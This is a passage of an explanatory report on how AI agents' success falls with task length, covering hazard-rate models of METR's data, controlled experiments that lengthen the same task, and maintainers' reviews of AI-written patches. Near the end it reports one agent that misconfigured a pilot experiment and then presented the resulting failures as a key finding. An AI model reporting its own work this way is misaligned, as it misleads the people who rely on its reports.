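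Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fit about as well as the logistic curves, which have one more parameter. Under the theory, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

If the hazard halves at a steady pace, horizons at all success rates double at that pace. In this theory, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. The 99% horizon would therefore reach a given task length three and a half years after the 50% horizon at the original seven-month doubling time, or a little over two years after it at TH1.1's 131 days. On the logistic curve with b = 0.8, the delay at 131 days per doubling would be about three years.

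A constant hazard fits the results for people less well. Their 50% horizon was 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would put their success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

### Many steps, or one hard step

In recorded runs, agents are much more likely to make an error right after another error, which contradicts the assumption that each step fails independently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled every step of agents' runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

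Clustered errors are compatible with a constant hazard. Success depends on how often a fatal mistake begins, and that rate could be steady even if each mistake leads to others. But the same researchers found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. This is harder to reconcile with a theory in which one failed subtask ends the attempt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model and notes that real runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

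A rival theory is that models fail because of a task's hardest step. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain an unusually hard one. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, describes this as a lottery. The task gets n random numbers, with n proportional to its length, and the model gets m, with m reflecting its ability. The model succeeds if it has the highest number. Since every number is equally likely to be the highest, the probability of success is m/(m + n), which is METR's logistic curve with a steepness of exactly 1.

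In METR's data, the fitted steepness for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and was usually a little below 1. Errors in the human completion times flatten the curve, which could explain why the steepness was usually below 1. The fits used METR's original code, so the penalty that METR later corrected probably flattened the curves too.

The lottery model leaves out failures on easier steps, just as the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. In reply, Ord suggested modelling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the AI must pass. He described the constant hazard as a null hypothesis that would probably be beaten eventually.

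The difference matters when dividing up a long job. If the hazard is constant, a person could check an 8-hour task after every hour's worth of work and have the model redo any hour that failed. With perfect checks and independent attempts, the job would take about nine hour-sized attempts on average. If one hard step causes the failures, the model may fail at it every time, leaving that step to the person.

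### Weibull fits and a falling hazard

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had concluded that the constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. The reason was another researcher's refit of METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord puts most of them at about 0.6, and Zhao gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

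With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time a run gets twice as far into its task. If a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours gets through the first 8 hours of a task, it has a 70% chance of getting through the next 8, compared with 50% under a constant hazard. Its success rate on 32-hour tasks is 20% instead of 6%. But with the 50% horizon fixed at 8 hours, a falling hazard also means more early failures, so the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours instead of 2.6, and the 99% horizon is 25 seconds instead of 7 minutes.

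On this reading, people do better on very long tasks than a model with the same 50% horizon. But the human estimate of k = 0.37 deserves caution. Taken literally, it implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has a 99% horizon of a third of a second. METR's contractors also often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which flattens their success curve and lowers the estimate.

As models improved, k barely changed, and the gains came from a lower hazard throughout the task. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, but its estimated k was similar to other models'. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise.

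The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two differ most at the extremes, where Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Constant hazards that look like a falling one

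The estimates of k come from comparing different tasks. METR records whether a model completes an 8-hour task and whether it completes a 16-hour task, but not whether a run on the longer task is still on course halfway through. Zhao argues that such data can't show that the hazard falls during a task, because the same curve arises when the hazard is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. Ord raised this possibility earlier, in a 2025 footnote.

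Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and the model has a half-life of 3 hours on the hard tasks and 32 hours on the easy ones.

| Human completion time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Logistic curve, h = 8 hours, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 79% | 98% | 89% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 96% | 79% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 92% | 66% | 64% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
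| 16 hours | 2% | 71% | 37% | 36% |
| 32 hours | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The average over all tasks is close to the logistic curve, especially from 4 hours upwards. The hazard calculated from this average alone is 11% in the first hour, 5% in the ninth and 3% in the seventeenth, although the model's hazard does not fall on any individual task. It appears to fall because nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

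In this example, the second 8 hours of a hard task are exactly as risky as the first 8. A user who believed that the hazard falls over time might leave a run unattended after 8 hours, mistakenly thinking the dangerous part was over.

### What the curve can rule out

Mixing easy and hard tasks makes a success curve flatter. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a steepness b of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or entirely from tasks with rising hazards if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A curve with b above 1 is too steep for any mixture of constant hazards, and in Zhao's theoretical model, where each task's hazard has the Weibull form, only rising hazards can produce it. A success curve can therefore never rule out rising hazards, however precisely METR measures it.

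We can check whether constant hazards are possible from a model's published 50% and 80% horizons. On a logistic curve, the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/b) times the 50% horizon, so it is at most a quarter as long exactly when b is at most 1. Constant hazards are ruled out if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, but if it is less, the hazard within a task could be constant, rising or falling. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon on METR's corrected curve, so all three are possible.

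The check works only for logistic curves. A single constant hazard gives a ratio of 0.32, which the check would misclassify as a rising hazard. For ratios between 0.25 and 0.32, the conclusion therefore depends on which curve one assumes, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

Whether the steepness is above or below 1 can also depend on how one fits the curve. METR's published horizons for GPT-5 under TH1 imply a steepness of about 0.8, but Zhao's fit to the TH1 data gives 1.11. Zhao finds a steepness above 1 for 15 of 32 models under TH1 and for 1 of 20 under TH1.1, but gives no error bars for these estimates.

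### What two successes add

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that a single success curve lacks. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, with a half-life L that varies between tasks. A run passes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/L), so two independent runs both pass with probability 2^(−2t/L), which is also the chance that one run passes a task twice as long with the same half-life. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average. In the example with hard and easy tasks, two runs should both pass on 37% of 8-hour tasks, because single runs pass 37% of 16-hour tasks.

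For other hazards, Zhao shows that two runs both pass a task as often as one run passes a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is below 2 if the hazard rises within tasks and above 2 if it falls.

GPT-5's results near its horizon resembled the mixed model's. In the mixed model, two runs would both pass on 42% of tasks. These are the one-third of tasks it always passes, plus a quarter of the one-third it passes half the time. Single runs reach 42% at about 12 hours on the logistic curve in the table, which is 1.5 times the horizon and implies that k is about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría's ratio of 2.39 between ordinary and four-out-of-four horizons implies the same value, whereas constant hazards would give a ratio of four.

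Zhao estimated k for each model from METR's runs. In the main analyses, no 95% interval for k was entirely below 1, so they gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard. For leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), many intervals were entirely above 1.

| Results used | Leading models with k clearly above 1, TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
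| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with timed human baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The bottom row is a serious weakness, because METR guessed the lengths of most long tasks in TH1.1. Mixing guessed and measured times might create part of the effect, though Zhao could not identify the cause. Shared faults between runs would also raise the estimate of k. To explain why any leading model's k is above 1 under TH1.1, these faults would have to add a correlation of at least 0.26, but Zhao's measured upper limit across all models was 0.09. For the leading models under TH1, the corresponding measurement was too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

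### Is the start of a long task as hard as a short task?

Even a reliable estimate of k doesn't show what happens within a task unless the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. A 16-hour task would have to begin like an 8-hour task of the same difficulty and then continue for another 8 hours. Real long tasks may be harder from the start, for instance because they involve a larger codebase.

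If a model passes 80% of 8-hour tasks of some kind, then with k = 1.6 it passes 51% of comparable 16-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would give 64%. The model may get through the first 8 hours of the longer task 80% of the time, as before, but the next 8 only 64% of the time. Alternatively, the longer task might be harder throughout, so that the model gets through each half 71% of the time. Both explanations give 51%, and repeating the runs won't tell them apart. A manager would want to know which is true in order to decide whether to supervise the whole task more closely or only the second half.

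Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of tasks can refute the prefix assumption in special cases, such as when models do better on longer tasks. Otherwise, no statistical method can detect from these results that the assumption is false. Distinguishing the explanations requires recording whether runs are still correct at a fixed point partway through. When Zhao recorded this on an artificial task, the assumption failed.

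### Project Euler

A second dataset comes from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs and submitting a single number. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems. For each problem, they used the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solving times as the human completion time.

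For each of 22 systems, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted an exponential curve that starts at 100% success. The median R² was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to its logistic 50% horizon of 4.3 hours. The fit for GPT-5.1 was poor, with an R² of 0.47. Each system had only six points, and changing the number of groups moved GPT-5.4's half-life between 3.8 and 5.0 hours. They also left out groups in which a system solved nothing, which can hide a steep fall in success on the hardest problems.

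The logistic fits point to such a fall. Holmes and Schmitt report 50% and 80% horizons for 19 systems, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is above a quarter for all of them, ranging from 0.32 for GPT-5.4 to 0.62 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For eight systems, it stays above a quarter even with the lowest plausible 80% horizon and the highest plausible 50% horizon. On METR's tasks the ratio is usually below a quarter. One likely reason for the difference is that Project Euler problems vary less in difficulty, which flattens the curve.

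The choice of human times can also change the conclusion. If the human time is the mean for the 50 fastest solvers instead of the five fastest, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon rises from 4.3 hours to 107 and its 80% horizon rises from 1.4 hours to 17, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon drops to 0.16. The larger group's times are less reliable because it probably includes people who started hours or days after the site published a problem. The ratios for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stay above 0.25 with either group.

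A steep curve on Project Euler is also weak evidence that systems make more mistakes as they go on. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a problem usually depends on finding one mathematical insight, after which little is left to get wrong. A three-hour problem may simply require an insight that is harder to find; it doesn't start with a complete twenty-minute problem. A system that never finds the insight can fail without making any mistakes.

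## Controlled experiments: making the same task longer

METR's long tasks may be harder than its short ones from the first step, so comparing them can't show how length alone affects AI success rates. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks that they can lengthen without changing the original steps.

### Identical first steps, different results

Zhao ran four such experiments in November 2026. The task is a chain of simple calculations. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and works out each new number with the rule

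x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k

where a_k and b_k are the k-th entries of the lists. If the chain is at 2 and the next entries are 3 and 1, the next number is 7. A program can check every step. The 24-step version is exactly the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so those steps require the same calculations in both.

Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length. Three experiments tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Both models reasoned before answering. Because 24 steps proved too easy for gpt-oss-20b in a trial, Zhao used 48 and 96 steps for that model. Zhao preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and main tests before seeing any results, but kept the documents privately rather than filing them with an outside registry.

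In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain ended there, but in 573 (72%) when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on those 24 steps was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and the same for 18. All the later experiments also showed a drop.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
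|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Second, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

Under the recommended settings, the extra failures came late in the shared part. The gap was only 2 points at step 18. Among runs still correct at that point, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain was about to end and 13.4% when it continued.

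### The effect of longer lists

Doubling the chain makes the lists twice as long and requires the model to output twice as many numbers. To separate these changes, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the numbers. This required adding a sentence to the instructions, so Zhao tested the effect of that sentence too.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, third experiment | gpt-oss-20b |
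|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Longer lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More numbers requested | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total drop, before rounding of the parts | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole drop, and the effect of requesting more numbers is too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists account for about half. Part of the rest may come from Zhao counting 69 of the 800 long runs as failures because they gave no readable answer. If all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

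The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's input. Long inputs were already known to hurt performance in some cases. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found losses of 13.9 to 85% in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, even when models could retrieve everything they needed. But researchers usually study this effect with far longer inputs. In Zhao's task, the model may be reading the wrong list entry, since most of its first errors are consistent with using a nearby one. This evidence is weak because the numbers are so small that many errors are also consistent with using a distant entry. The longer lists also led to responses 1.42 times as long, so the extra reasoning could be the cause instead of the lookup.

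### Where the success curve puts the failures

In the first experiment, 28% of Qwen3-8B's runs on a 48-step chain had failed by the halfway point. Someone who read the plot of success rate against number of steps as a record of one task unfolding would put that figure at 13%, because the curve is at 87% at 24 steps. They would wrongly place more than half of the failures from the first half of the chain in the second half.

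The same mistake is possible with METR's success curves, because the success rate at 8 hours comes from 8-hour tasks, not from the midpoint of 16-hour tasks. It can also distort estimates of the hazard. For Qwen3-8B, Zhao estimated a higher Weibull shape k (see the previous section) from final results than from steps within runs, for example 7.45 against 4.20. Zhao considers the size of the gap unreliable, but both estimates are far above 1, so the hazard did rise during these chains, though less steeply than the final results suggested.

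Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct 24th number. Failure rates fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per six steps, about the same as for an ordinary 24-step chain, so the second half was no harder in itself. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that splitting a long repetitive sequence into separate prompts resets error accumulation. But Zhao had to supply the correct halfway value, and on a real project somebody would have to check the first half to get one.

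### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Agents in recorded runs often make several errors in a row, but a hard stretch of the task could cause all of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by planting errors. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. The task doesn't require planning or knowledge of any facts.

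If task length is counted in steps, the constant-hazard theory predicts that a model with accuracy p per step has a success rate of s on tasks of ln s / ln p steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Real models' accuracy on later steps fell well below their first-step accuracy. Without reasoning before each answer, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy over those turns must have averaged less than 95.5%.

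Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error didn't make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after 100 correct turns, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

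Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. But reasoning may not solve the problem in general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and found that performance dropped by 10 to 20% across eight reasoning tasks. The difference may arise because a failed solution, unlike a wrong total, contains a line of argument that a model can imitate.

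A single error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger of up to 400 records and number each one. When Serval added 10 to the model's count partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the true count before each record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

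Serval's ledger also shows how steps that look alike can become harder as a task goes on. The model had to flag any record it had seen before, and its error rate on this part rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. The rise came from missed repeats of records 150 or 300 steps back, which can only occur late, and from new records wrongly flagged as repeats. The model missed no more repeats from 5 or 40 steps back than it had in the first 200 steps.

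### Joining tasks that have nothing to do with each other

The parts of a chain depend on each other. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting 3, 6, 10 or 20 separate questions into one prompt. They used questions that the model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts. They compared the results with fresh runs on the single questions, so that luck in the first three attempts would not show up as a drop in accuracy.

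Accuracy per question fell on six of the eight datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when each prompt contained ten questions. Running out of context doesn't explain the drop, since most responses used less than a quarter of it. The other two datasets need little reasoning, and combining their questions helped most models.

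Li and colleagues trace the drop to how much the models reason about each question. With k questions in the prompt, the reasoning per question in open models shrank to roughly k^m of its original length, with a median m of −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore got about 29% as much reasoning as it would have alone. Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion on all questions, but the drop was largest on those that normally needed long reasoning. Cutting off the reasoning on single questions at the same length produced the same pattern with larger drops. Li and colleagues also cite *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which tested the effect of irrelevant text, as evidence that such text shortens reasoning too.

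Making a task longer probably lowers accuracy in more than one way. Shorter reasoning does not obviously explain the drop in accuracy on Zhao's chains, because Qwen3-8B's output per step rose from 144 to 195 tokens as the chain doubled in length. But when Zhao replaced the chain with unrelated sums, output per sum fell from 54 to 48 tokens, and accuracy on the first 24 sums fell by 3.6 points.

Under METR's definition, ten unrelated questions are ten short tasks, even if they are all in one prompt. But a success rate measured on separate short tasks may overestimate success on each question in a batch. In the 20-part job from the section on scoring rules, a drop in the success rate per part from 95% to 88% would cut the chance of getting every part right from 36% to 8%.

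### From number chains to a day of software work

These experiments show that length can cause failures on work a model can otherwise do, but not how many failures on eight-hour software tasks have this cause. An agent with a computer could do Zhao's chain or the running total with a few lines of code and make no mistakes. Software tasks also don't come with each step specified in advance. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

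Step counts are also a poor substitute for human completion time. With 80% accuracy required, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values in a single response and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 120. This 18-fold gap doesn't mean GPT-5 could do projects 18 times as long. People could split such a sum between them, so METR wouldn't count it as a long task.

Most of the synthetic tasks also count a run as failed from its first error, whereas a programmer who sees a failing test can fix the bug. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error also recovered from 56.8% of later ones. But Sinha and colleagues judged by hand that 20 to 48% of failed runs from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks resembled the spiral of repeated mistakes in their experiment. It is often debatable whether a step in such a run is correct.

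*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. Agents had to repair and complete jobs in simulated business software, with up to 20 linked sub-tasks. Across 19 models, the success rate was 93% on single sub-tasks and 74% on chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Multiplying the success rates of the individual sub-tasks would predict only 41%. Success therefore fell less with length than it would have if errors were independent, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. This is partly because the grader didn't check every intermediate step. Successful runs also typically needed only 14 actions, so a chain of 20 sub-tasks was much less than 20 times as long as one.

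Zhao's design could also be applied to software. One task might ask for a program that imports customer data, and a longer task might ask for the same program plus a reporting tool. The same tests would check the import in both. If the import failed more often in the longer task, it would be better to assign the two parts separately. METR's published data contain no such pairs, since each task has only one length.

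## Expert review: passing the tests and doing the job

METR uses programs to decide whether a run passes, and a program can check only what its author thought to test. Companies and open-source projects usually also want code that other people can read and maintain, with documentation and its own tests. METR and Epoch AI have both had people judge finished work as a whole, and both found that work that scored well is often not good enough to use without changes.

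### Fifteen submissions, none ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of scoring on 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature, from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js (about 8 million lines of code) and three from hypothesis (about 100,000). Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, then ran tests that the agent had not seen, written by the person who had made the original change for each issue.

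The agent's code passed all of these tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's researchers then read one run per task and looked for five kinds of fault. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the human author's solution on GitHub. None of the 15 submissions they reviewed was good enough to add to the project without more work.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
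|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked, but the last four faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed.

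Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate how often such code is acceptable. Even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance that all four in METR's sample were unacceptable. Both projects are also large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards for documentation and formatting. METR points out that much other software has looser requirements, so agents might do better there.

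The result is also dated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of roughly 12 hours. The comparison with the older model's success curve is still useful. With a horizon of 56 minutes and a steepness of 0.8, the curve predicts a 43% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR found. If anything, the agent did better than predicted, because the 1.3 hours is the maintainers' time, and a newcomer would have needed longer, which would lower the prediction. METR's benchmark therefore gave a fair idea of how often the agent's code would work, but not of how often a maintainer could use it.

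### Asking the maintainers

In the 2025 comparison, METR's own researchers had to guess what the projects would accept. In March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest what they would accept. All three projects are part of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Patches from the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the automatic tests on 30 of the issues, and patches from the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 63.

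METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from, and mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers evidently disagree, or change their minds, about a good deal of acceptable work, so 100% would be an unfair standard for AI patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

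After correcting for the reviewers' inconsistency, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the pass rates on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the correction. Even with this correction, roughly half of the patches that passed would not have gone into the project.

The correction is based on 47 patches, so the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected gap would be about 17 to 30 points, which is still substantial.

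If maintainers accepted passing work from the invented model, which passes half of its 8-hour tasks, at the same rate as in METR's SWE-bench study, its corrected success rate at 8 hours would be a little under 30%. But the human patches for the SWE-bench issues changed only about 17 lines on average, while those in the 2025 comparison changed more than 500. Reviewers have more to object to in longer work, so the acceptance rate might be lower on 8-hour tasks. The lower acceptance rate in 2025 fits this idea, but the two studies also differ in their models and reviewers.

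### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches solved the issue but broke other code, and some did not solve the issue even though they had passed the tests.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches whose main function was wrong. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems, whereas the older model's would have failed the tests. A binary outcome would have hidden this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

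Acceptance rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). METR treats this as weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the trend reversed. So the study shows a gap between passing the tests and being accepted, but can't show whether that gap is growing.

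Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. To look for such cases, METR showed the maintainers 31 AI patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues. In the 2025 comparison, all 11 submissions that failed the tests had a faulty main function. Overly strict tests therefore explain few of the failures in either study, though people had already screened SWE-bench Verified's tests for this problem.

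Models may also have seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing the benchmark for this reason. Such contamination could make both the pass rates and the acceptance rates higher than they would be on new problems. It probably doesn't explain the gap between them, because a model that remembered the human solution should have satisfied the maintainers as well as the tests.

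### How much repair does rejected work need?

A rejected patch may still save its user a lot of time. If it only lacks a paragraph of documentation, the maintainer can add one, so calling the run a failure would understate what the agent did.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring each of the 15 submissions from 2025 up to standard. The four that had passed the tests would need 26 minutes on average, and none would need less than 15. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other 11. The maintainers had taken about 78 minutes on average to write the change from scratch, so by these estimates a submission that passed saved about 50 minutes and one that failed saved about 30.

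On these numbers, both the 38% and the zero are misleading, because the code that passed still needed a third of the original work and even the code that failed was useful. But nobody made the repairs. METR's researchers judged how far each submission was from the finished human version by comparing the two, and METR calls the results very rough. A maintainer would have no finished version to compare with and would first have to find the faults.

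The March study offers another way to test the reply. The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. METR then counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and was rated above 80%. This is a low bar, since about 85% of the human patches cleared it. If most rejected patches had needed only a little polish, the scores on this measure should have nearly matched the test scores. Instead, the corrected scores were only about half the test scores.

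We can use the uncorrected gaps to estimate what happened to 100 attempts by an average model in the study, assuming that every accepted patch also cleared the 80% bar.

| Result | Attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 43 |
| Passed, but less than 80% of the way to acceptable | 24 |
| Passed and nearly acceptable, but rejected | 11 |
| Accepted | 22 |

So the reply is right about perhaps a third of the patches that passed the tests and were then rejected. The other two thirds had more wrong with them. Even for the near misses, "80% of the way" is a maintainer's impression, not a share of the working time.

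A stronger version of the reply is that the agents got no feedback. Human contributors rarely get a patch accepted at the first attempt, and the human patches in the March study had already been revised in response to maintainers' comments. The agents had one attempt and no comments. Telling an agent that it forgot the documentation takes a few seconds, and the agent might do the rest. For this reason METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The other study did not let agents revise their work either, so for now acceptance rates like these are best read as success rates for first drafts. METR suggests timing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, which would directly measure how long repairs take.

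### Most of the marks and no passes

Software can be checked with tests, but Epoch AI's staff also plan research projects, design graphics and write short articles, and much of this work can't be checked automatically. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI published one researcher's attempt to get the best available agents to do his job. The agents failed all of the tasks he chose. Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks from its employees' regular work and graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to those employees.

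In the November round, Hong reported an average score of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 therefore has a success rate of zero if passing requires meeting the full standard, but with a threshold of 80% the same work would earn at least one pass, and probably many more, because its average is above 80%.

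The scores come from a rubric. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would assess an employee, and only a score of 100% would justify handing the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye describe the October round, which included six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

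An AI's work can score high and still be useless. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report would mislead readers even if the code ran, the charts were clear and the rest of the analysis was sound. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

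Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be getting their marks from the easier items. For instance, the models suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A model with 65% of the marks may therefore have done much less than 65% of the work, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

There were no passes partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A collection that drops tasks once models can do them will always show few passes. The result therefore shows that models could not yet take over the tasks Epoch still gives to people, but not that they can't do any of its work.

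Whether a model passes a task also depends on the standard used to judge it. According to Hong, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee. METR's human completion times refer to contractors and new hires, so a model could pass a task by METR's standard and fail it by Epoch's. A manager using a published success rate needs to know whether the work has to reach a contractor's level or an employee's.

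### Tasks that call for judgement

In the November 2026 update that introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also covered work that is even harder to check with tests. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

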